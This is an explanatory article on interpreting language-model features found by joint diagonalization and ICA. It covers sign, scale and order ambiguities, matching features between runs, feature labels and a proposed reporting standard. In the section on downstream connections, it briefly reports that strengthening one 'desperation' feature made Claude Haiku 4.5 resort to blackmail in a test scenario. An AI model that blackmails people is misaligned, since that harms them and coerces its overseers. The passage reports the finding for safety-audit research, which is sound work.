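An analyst can choose a sign from the shape of the coefficient's distribution. Nordhausen and Oja suggest requiring each component's mean to be above its median, which suits a feature that is usually absent. If a coefficient is 10 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1 and its median is 0, so the rule makes the coefficient positive when the feature is present. Requiring positive skewness (the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cubed standard deviation) gives the same sign, since the skewness here is 9.8.

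But the two rules can disagree. A coefficient that is 0 on 40 percent of tokens, 1 on 55 percent and 5 on the remaining 5 percent has positive skewness, but its mean of 0.8 is below its median of 1. Both rules also fail for symmetric distributions such as the Gaussian. With 100,000 independent tokens, the sample skewness of a Gaussian feature has a standard error of about 0.008 and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

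The sign of a feature's skewness can also depend on the condition. Suppose a feature for formal writing is 1 on 10 percent of tokens in chat logs and 90 percent of tokens in contracts, and 0 on the rest. Its skewness is 2.7 in the chat logs, −2.7 in the contracts, and zero in an equal mixture of the two.

The analyst can also choose the sign by the feature's effect on the output. They pick a quantity, such as the score of the word "Paris", and orient each writing direction a so that adding it raises that quantity. If g is the gradient of the quantity, the effect of a small addition is gᵀa, which changes sign with a. This ties the sign to something the network does, but it works only if the effect tends to have the same sign across contexts. If g is (1, 0) in half the contexts and (−1, 0) in the other half, feature 1 has a strong effect in every context but an average effect of zero. The method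 also can't orient a feature that the later layers ignore, and two output quantities can imply opposite signs. Hewitt's vector steered a model towards different tasks at different strengths, so an orientation found with small changes may not hold for large ones.

### Scale

Dividing feature 2's writing direction by 3 multiplies its coefficient by 3 and its variance by 9. In condition 1, this raises feature 2's variance from 1 to 9 while feature 1's stays at 4, although the network and the text haven't changed. Which feature varies more therefore depends on the units of the two coefficients.

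Two conventions for fixing the scale are common. One sets the length of every writing direction to 1, and the other sets the variance of every coefficient to 1, which Hyvärinen and Oja call the most natural choice for random variables. With several conditions, an analyst using the second convention must also decide where the variance should be 1. The table includes the third condition from the earlier example, in which the variances were 2 and 3.

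| Convention | Feature 1's variance in conditions 1, 2, 3 | Feature 2's variance in conditions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficients | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 3 |
| Writing directions of length 1 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 8, 6 |
| Variance 1 in condition 1 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | 1, 4, 3 |
| Variance 1 in condition 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 0.25, 1, 0.75 |

In condition 3, feature 2 has six times the variance of feature 1 if condition 1 is the reference, but less than half the variance of feature 1 if condition 2 is.

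Unit length puts the coefficients in the same units as the activations. A feature's variance is then the average squared length of what it adds to the activation, and these variances sum to the activation's total variance. In condition 1, the variances are 4 and 2, and their sum, 6, equals the sum of the diagonal entries of C₁. But lengths depend on the activation's coordinates, so doubling one coordinate changes the relative scales of the features. The unit-variance convention, which Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen impose by whitening with a reference matrix, avoids this.

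However, scaling features to unit variance removes information about their size. It gives a direction that hardly varies the same variance as one that dominates the activation, and magnifies any estimation error in it. The convention also affects which feature looks most active. For the activation (2.5, 1), the original coefficients are 1.5 and 1. Dividing them by the standard deviations in condition 1 gives 0.75 and 1, which makes feature 2 the larger. Liu and Han's component browser ranks components by absolute score after whitening, so the top components are those that are unusually strong relative to their own typical variation, which may not be the ones that add most to the activation.

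### Order

PCA can rank its components by variance because its directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. *σ-PCA* (2023) points out that ICA cannot recover the variances or order of its components without prior knowledge. The same is true of joint diagonalization, so the name "Feature 7" means only that the feature is the seventh row of the matrix the algorithm returned.

An analyst can sort the features by a quantity that doesn't depend on their scale. Nordhausen and Oja sort by eigenvalue, which for two covariance matrices means sorting by the ratio of each feature's two variances. The order then depends on which conditions are compared. In the example, the ratios of condition 1 to condition 2 are 4 and 1/4, which put feature 1 first, but the ratios of condition 3 to condition 1 are 0.5 and 3, which put feature 2 first. Near-ties also make the order unstable. In the earlier calculation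 with 768 evenly spaced features, neighbouring ratios differed by about as much as the sampling error, so a new sample would reorder many features.

Order matters less within a single joint solution. The same row of B gives a feature's coefficient in every condition, so the seventh feature in Python is also the seventh in French, with the same sign and scale. If an analyst instead runs ICA separately on each of ten conditions, every result has its own order and signs, and the analyst has to work out which components correspond.

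Audio researchers face this problem when they separate voices in an echoing room. Many of their methods split the sound into frequencies and separate each frequency on its own. Scheibler (2020), in *Generalized Minimal Distortion Principle for Blind Source Separation*, explains that these methods must then align the sources across frequencies, either by clustering them or by modelling all the frequencies jointly. Misaligning the sources would attach one speaker's low frequencies to another's high ones. Liu and Han face a similar problem across layers because they fit ICA to each layer independently. Their browser links components in adjacent layers by the cosine similarity of their directions.

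Separate fits can also remove information about scale. If each condition is normalized to unit variance separately, every feature has variance 1 in every condition, and the results no longer show the differences in variance that joint diagonalization relies on.

### Quantities that do not change

Suppose we multiply the reading direction bⱼ of feature j by a nonzero number c. Its coefficient sⱼ is also multiplied by c, its writing direction aⱼ is divided by c, and its variance in every condition is multiplied by c². Several combinations of these are unaffected, because the factors cancel:

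| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line of the writing direction | 0° | 45° |
| Line of the reading direction | 135° | 90° |
| Projection aⱼbⱼᵀ | rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Contribution aⱼsⱼ to the activation (2.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Variance in condition 1 divided by variance in condition 2 | 4 | 1/4 |

*Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) shows that the source separation model has a unique answer if we describe it with lines (one-dimensional subspaces) instead of vectors. A line includes both a direction and its opposite. Reordering changes only which feature we call j.

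The projection aⱼbⱼᵀ combines the two lines. Multiplying an activation by it computes the feature's coefficient sⱼ and multiplies the writing direction aⱼ by that coefficient, which gives the contribution aⱼsⱼ. The projection for feature 1 moves (2.5, 1) parallel to feature 2's writing direction until it reaches the horizontal axis at (1.5, 0). The usual perpendicular projection would give (2.5, 0), which includes part of feature 2. The projections for the two features add up to the identity matrix, so their contributions add up to the activation.

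Lahat argues that when the mixing matrix is unknown, a component's contribution is better defined than its coefficient. Lahat then uses only projections to rewrite the equations that the best-fitting basis satisfies. An analyst could therefore describe the whole solution without choosing scales or signs.

Removing feature 1's contribution from (2.5, 1) leaves (1, 1) under any choice of sign and scale. But "adding five units of feature 1" depends on that choice, and could mean moving the activation any distance in either direction unless the analyst gives the vector that was added.

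The variance ratio compares one feature's variance across conditions, so it doesn't depend on the feature's units. Feature 1 has four times as much variance in condition 1 as in condition 2. The ratio between two features' variances in the same condition does depend on their units, as the reversal in condition 3 showed. To compare features, the analyst can use the variance of each feature's contribution to the activation. In condition 1, feature 1 accounts for 4 of the total variance of 6, and feature 2 for the other 2. These shares are the same for every member of the ambiguity group, but they depend on the activation's coordinates.

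### The minimal distortion principle

Audio researchers already report contributions, which they call source images, meaning each source as the microphones would have recorded it alone. In the conference abstract *Minimal Distortion Principle for Blind Source Separation*, Matsuoka (2002) observes that researchers often treat the choice of scale as unimportant and settle it without a definite basis, and argues that an appropriate normalization matters. Scheibler gives the practical reason that separated voices typically do not sound natural at all when each frequency has its own arbitrary scale.

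Under the minimal distortion principle, the separated signal should differ as little as possible from the original recording. For a readout y = bᵀx, this means finding the vector a that minimizes the average of ‖x − ay‖². The solution is an ordinary regression of the activation on the readout:

a = Cb / (bᵀCb)

In condition 1 of the example, b = (1, −1) gives C₁b = (4, 0) and bᵀC₁b = 4, so a = C₁b / (bᵀC₁b) = (1, 0), the correct writing direction. If the algorithm had returned b = (−2, 2), the formula would give a = (−0.5, 0). The readout y would be multiplied by −2, so the contribution ay would be the same. The formula is the correction that Haufe and colleagues recommend for classifier weights, but it also fixes the scale.

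A simpler method, projection back, takes a from the corresponding column of B⁻¹. It agrees with regression if the features are uncorrelated, so a difference between the two is a sign of correlation. In the earlier case where C₃ is the identity and the mixing model fails, projection back still gives (1, 0) for feature 1. Regression in condition 3 gives (0.5, −0.5), because the regression vector includes everything in the activation that varies with feature 1. An analyst could compute the regression vector separately in each condition and treat any disagreement larger than sampling error as a sign that the basis doesn't fit.

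Projection back guarantees that the contributions add up to the activation, which regression does not. But Scheibler notes that projection back can be unstable if B is poorly conditioned, which could happen when writing directions are nearly parallel. In simulations of speech in 100 rooms, projection back was slightly more faithful to the original sound with two separation algorithms and less faithful with a third. The average differences were all below 1 decibel.

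Scheibler's own method replaces the squared error with a measure that is less affected by a few large residuals. The residual after subtracting one voice is mostly other voices, which are occasionally very loud, and minimizing squared error can distort the target voice to reduce those peaks. The change improved separation by up to 2 decibels without adding distortion. Language-model activations also have rare, very large values, so squared-error regression could have the same weakness there.

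### Why a free rotation is worse

A free rotation is a different kind of ambiguity because it changes the lines themselves. In the earlier case of proportional profiles, (4, 8) and (1, 2), rotating the rescaled features by 45 degrees gave the reading directions (1, −3) and (1, 1). The matching writing directions lie at −45 and 18 degrees instead of 0 and 45.

| Basis | First contribution to (2.5, 1) | Second contribution to (2.5, 1) |
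|---|---|---|
| True features | (1.5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| After the 45-degree rotation | (−0.125, 0.125) | (2.625, 0.875) |

Both rows add up to the same activation, but they divide it differently. The rotation leaves the variance ratio unchanged only because the ratio is 1/2 for both features and for every blend of them. A rotation of 90 degrees would only swap the rescaled features and flip the sign of one, but any angle between 0 and 90 degrees makes each readout a mixture of the two.

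An analyst can choose a sign or a scale by convention, because every option describes the same feature. Choosing a rotation requires new information, such as a further condition or an assumption about the distributions, because each angle gives a different pair of features. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle describe ICA as removing the rotational freedom of PCA by requiring independence. This does not work for Gaussian features.

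Without new information, an analyst can still report the two features' combined contribution to each activation. Lahat extends the projection to groups of features by adding their members' projections. If features 3 and 7 have proportional profiles in a larger space, the sum a₃b₃ᵀ + a₇b₇ᵀ, which gives their combined contribution, is the same for every rotation.

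## What a feature's name can claim

One view is that a feature's sign, scale and order don't affect its meaning, just as a temperature means the same thing in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that each coordinate has a fixed meaning if every equally good solution contains the same coordinates, apart from changes that don't mix them. The opposing view is that a label such as "approval" implies a direction and an amount, and both depend on conventions that the label leaves out.

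An analyst can test the two views on particular claims by flipping a feature's sign, multiplying its coefficient by 3, moving it to another row of the list, and checking whether each claim is still true.

| Claim | What it depends on | What makes it definite |
|---|---|---|
| "This direction varies four times as much in condition 1 as in condition 2" | None of the three | A definition of the two conditions |
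| "Positive values mean approval" | Sign | A sign rule, and evidence for each side |
| "This feature is stronger than that one" | Scale | A common unit |
| "The feature is active above 3" | Sign and scale | A percentile in a named condition |
| "Adding five units changes the answer" | Sign and scale | The vector added |
| "Feature 312 here is feature 312 there" | Order | A matching rule and a score |

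The first claim holds under any rescaling because rescaling multiplies both variances by the same factor. The other claims depend on sign, scale or order, which a label alone does not fix. They become definite once the analyst states a convention.

### Positive and negative values

Suppose an analyst names a feature "approval" and chooses its sign so that approving reviews score higher. The mixing model subtracts the mean, so a score of zero means average approval, and a negative score means below-average approval, which need not be disapproval. If the coefficient is 1 on the 80 percent of tokens that express approval and 0 on the other 20 percent, which are neutral, the centred scores are 0.2 and −0.8. The neutral tokens then have negative scores, and the largest in absolute value, although no token in the sample expresses disapproval.

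Covariance matrices can't be used to choose a better zero point for a feature's coefficient, because adding a constant to the coefficient doesn't change the matrices. Evidence about one side of a feature also doesn't show what the other side represents, which is why Liu and Han's annotators labelled the two sides of ICA components separately.

Even the sign of an activation can be too coarse for naming a neuron, as *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows for the gated neurons in many current language models. Such a neuron passes a gate value through a smooth function that keeps its sign, then multiplies the result by an input value. Its output is positive when both values are positive or both are negative. The GLUScope tool collects the strongest text examples separately for each of the four sign combinations.

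One neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B has a writing direction that promotes the word "again". Its strongest positive activations, up to 3.48, occur when its gate and input are both positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them. In the most common case, the gate is positive and the input is negative, and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest examples clearly involve "again", for instance after "once", only when the gate and input are both negative, which happens 17 percent of the time. Those activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's top activations would not include them.

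A feature from a joint diagonalizer is a single linear readout, so it has two sides rather than the four cases of a gated neuron. But if an analyst applied the method to the outputs of gated neurons, two of those four cases would already look alike in the data. The "again" neuron also shows that the interpretable examples may have moderate values, so annotators should see examples from the middle of the range as well as both ends.

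### Strength, thresholds and steering

A threshold of 3 becomes a threshold of 1 if the analyst divides the coefficient by 3. A percentile avoids this, because "the top 1 percent of tokens" selects the same tokens at any scale once the sign is fixed. The analyst still has to name the condition in which the percentile is computed. In the two-feature example, feature 1 has a standard deviation of 2 in condition 1 and 1 in condition 2. If its coefficient is Gaussian, only about two tokens in a million in condition 2 exceed the value that marks the top 1 percent in condition 1.

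Steering strengths also depend on which condition sets the unit. "Two standard deviations of feature 1" means adding (4, 0) to the activation if the standard deviation is measured in condition 1, but (2, 0) if it is measured in condition 2. Multiplying the feature's existing contribution by a factor needs no unit, but the result depends on where the analyst puts zero, and the change is small when the coefficient is near zero.

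### Matching features between runs

Two fits generally list their features in different orders, so tracking a feature from one to the other requires a matching rule. The usual method measures the similarity between each writing direction in one fit and each one in the other by the absolute value of their cosine, which ignores sign and scale. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Jedryszek and Crook matched SAE features this way.

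A simpler rule matches each feature to its most similar counterpart, even if several features share one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares this rule with one-to-one matching and finds that a feature scores higher under the simpler rule when its best counterpart is already matched to another feature. The difference may be small in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the new set of matched features overlapped with the old set by 98 percent.

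One-to-one matching suits joint diagonalization because two fits at the same layer return the same number of features. But the matching pairs every feature, even one that is missing from the second fit, so the analyst should report the similarity of each pair.

Cosines are only defined for directions in the same space, so they can't be used to compare features across models with different widths. Variance profiles can be compared across any two models that process the same texts. The correlation between two log profiles doesn't depend on the features' sign or scale, because rescaling a feature only adds a constant to the logarithms of its variances.

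Short profiles can match by chance, though. If log variances are normally distributed and change independently between conditions, a feature's best match among 768 unrelated features typically has a correlation of about 0.85 when there are ten conditions and about 0.43 when there are 50. Comparing profiles also cannot distinguish features with proportional profiles, which are the same features that joint diagonalization cannot separate.

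*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a much longer list for image models. It records each SAE feature's average activation on each of 50,000 images and matches features across training runs by the cosine between these lists. Matching features by direction instead ranked the compared methods in the same order. This supports using either rule to compare methods, but the two rules could match a particular feature differently.

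### What similarity thresholds hide

Researchers often count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. In the two-feature example, the writing directions are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. If a second fit found feature 2 but missed feature 1, the simpler matching rule would count feature 2 as a match for feature 1, although the two features are uncorrelated. Requiring the reading directions to agree as well would not prevent this mistake, because they are also 45 degrees apart.

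A threshold can also hide features that recur only sometimes. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 38 percent of features were neither stable nor unstable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar convention and leaves features that match in only some runs out of its classifier. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable group shrank for every type of SAE they compared, but the main differences between the types remained.

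*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings on two image models and paired their features one-to-one by writing direction. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

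Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both reading and writing directions, and 208 of them failed.

Li's preliminary checks support the bookkeeping view. Li reordered and rescaled an SAE's features, adjusting the reading directions to compensate, and all 640 test pairs passed. When Li instead left the writing directions unchanged and swapped the reading directions among features, none of the 640 passed.

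Li also gives a formula for the relative difference between what two features add to the activations at the layer:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here the two features' writing directions have length 1, c is the cosine between them, ρ is the cosine between the features' coefficients across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients divided by the size of the first's. Flipping one feature's sign changes the signs of both c and ρ, so the result stays the same.

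A threshold of 0.7 is lenient by this formula. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible difference is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r = cρ. With c = 0.7, the difference is therefore at least 0.51, twice the limit that Li allowed. A pair can meet that limit at the layer only if c is at least 0.87. For features 1 and 2 of the example, ρ is 0 and the difference is 3 when conditions 1 and 2 are pooled equally, so the pair fails by this measure even though it passed the cosine threshold.

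This measure predicted the wrong result on the output test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the cosines of the directions. But agreement at one layer does not guarantee agreement later. One pair had a difference of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

### When only a subspace can be named

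Nearly proportional variance profiles limit what a name can claim much more than sign, scale or order does. Suppose features 3 and 7 have such profiles, and each readout contains some of the other feature. If the leakage is 0.3, with both features scaled to equal variance, 8 percent of the readout's variance comes from the wrong feature, and the readout correlates at 0.96 with the right one. A label based on its strongest examples would probably still be right. If the leakage is 1, the two features contribute equally, and a label for either direction describes a mixture that arose by chance from the sample.

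The analyst can still name the plane that contains both features. The claim "This plane carries legal topic and formal style" remains true under any rotation within the plane, while "Direction 3 is legal topic" does not. To test the claim about the plane, the analyst can measure how well the two coordinates together predict both properties, or remove the plane's contribution and observe the effect. Joshi and colleagues count it among the common errors in interpretability to assign meanings to a subspace's axes when the evidence identifies only the subspace. The unstable SAE features that Gerasimov and colleagues found, which share a subspace across runs but not directions, are a likely example.

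Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only a shared subspace rather than individual directions, but that editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separate features.

An analyst can also name a group of correlated features that joint block diagonalization finds. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) finds the groups by solving a set of equations. With noisy matrices, the only exact solutions are generally multiples of the identity, which would put every feature in one group, so the method accepts approximate solutions within a tolerance. *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* bounds the error in the recovered groups, and the bound depends on the gap between the eigenvalues that distinguish them. An analyst who names a group should report the tolerance, because changing it could add or remove members.

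The choice of text can also leave a label ambiguous. If the honest texts in the sample are also formal, the direction could fit either "honesty" or "formality". Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to the combination of a feature and the examples used to contrast it. A label such as "approval in product reviews" is therefore safer than "approval", at least until someone has tested the feature on other kinds of text.

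### When a feature is active and what it does

A feature's reading direction determines when it is active and its writing direction determines what it adds, so labels based on the two can differ. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a language-model feature that is active on certain verbs and words such as "on", but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of". A list of the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal that effect.

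*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares the two kinds of label in several language models. Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly were generally better at describing what activates it, and labels based on its outputs were better at describing its effects, often by margins of up to 15 to 30 percent. Combining the sources improved performance on both tests.

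*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a score that an analyst can use to check whether the two labels agree. The score is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the tokens its writing direction most promotes. A low score suggests that the feature needs two labels.

Even when a feature's top examples and promoted words suggest the same label, that label may not predict what the feature does. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, 2026) describes two features with similar top examples and promoted words, all related to green. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the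 model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

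| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual evidence for a label was barely better than guessing. Connections to later features helped, but the best score was still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others' connections suggested discussing it. This distinction could matter for safety audits.

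### Labels from random networks

A label can be accurate even if the network learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then used it to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, scores fell almost to chance, so the patterns the labels described probably came from the text.

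In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores fail to show whether SAEs find anything the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing learned. The wording of labels may be more informative than their scores. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88 percent accuracy from their explanations alone.

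Joint diagonalization needs this comparison with the untrained network because an invertible random layer preserves every feature the method can find in the layer's input. If "question mark" labels a feature equally well before and after training, the label describes the text and provides no evidence about what training added.

A second control keeps the trained network but randomizes the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they constrained to be random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Successful interventions therefore also need to be compared with a random baseline. On synthetic data, three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the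 true features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

### Prediction, use and the choice of verb

Analysts may also name a feature after a labelled concept that its readout predicts. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt explain why this is weak evidence. A wide enough random network computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough to read out two hidden variables almost perfectly, but those variables accounted for only about 20 percent of the activations' variance, even in wide random networks.

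They propose measuring that share directly, by predicting the activation from the concept instead of the concept from the activation. In the image model DINOv3, linear probes explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions of objects in drawn scenes, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the activations. With random weights, the positions explained 2 percent of the variance in the activations. They also tested probes on a different drawing style. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one, so some of what training added carried over to the new style.

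Both tests apply to named features from a joint diagonalizer. In condition 1 of the example, feature 1 accounts for 67 percent of the variance. No single feature could account for more than 87 percent, the share of the largest principal component. A low share is evidence against calling a feature a main axis of the representation, but not against the claim that the network uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance measures underrate concepts in low-variance directions.

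Joshi and colleagues relate the strength of a claim to the kind of evidence behind it. Observing activations can support saying that a feature "predicts" something or "is active on" it, and changing activations can support saying that the feature "affects" something. "Represents", "encodes" and "computes" suggest more, for example that the model would have behaved differently on a particular input without the feature. Joshi and colleagues also point out that identifying a feature up to order and scale does not show that the model computes with it. Even a joint diagonalizer that fits perfectly therefore supports only the claim that a feature predicts something or is active on it.

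In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent of 185 claims used stronger language than the method supported. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model made the judgements, and the same model found a rate of 41.9 percent when the researchers reran it with a fixed prompt. They stress that strong wording does not mean the findings are wrong.

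### A reporting standard

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a general framework for evaluating interpretability claims. A named feature from a joint diagonalizer needs some more specific information:

1. The model, layer and data conditions, the feature's variance in each condition, and the fit on a condition left out of the estimate.
2. The reading and writing directions, with the rules for sign, scale and zero.
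3. The leakage from features with similar variance profiles, estimated from separate sets of documents. If it is large, the name should refer to the group.
4. For any claim that the feature recurs elsewhere, the matching rule, the similarity score and, where possible, the difference between the two features' contributions.
5. One label for when the feature is active, tested separately on each side, and another for what it does, with the vector added or removed and the prompts used.
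6. The results of the same tests on random directions and on an untrained network.
7. A verb no stronger than the evidence.

An entry for the earlier example might read: "Feature 12 predicts approval in product reviews. Its values are high on approving text and low on neutral text; we have not tested disapproving text. Setting the feature to its average did not change the model's answers on 200 prompts." This is harder to remember than "the approval feature", but another researcher could check every part of it.
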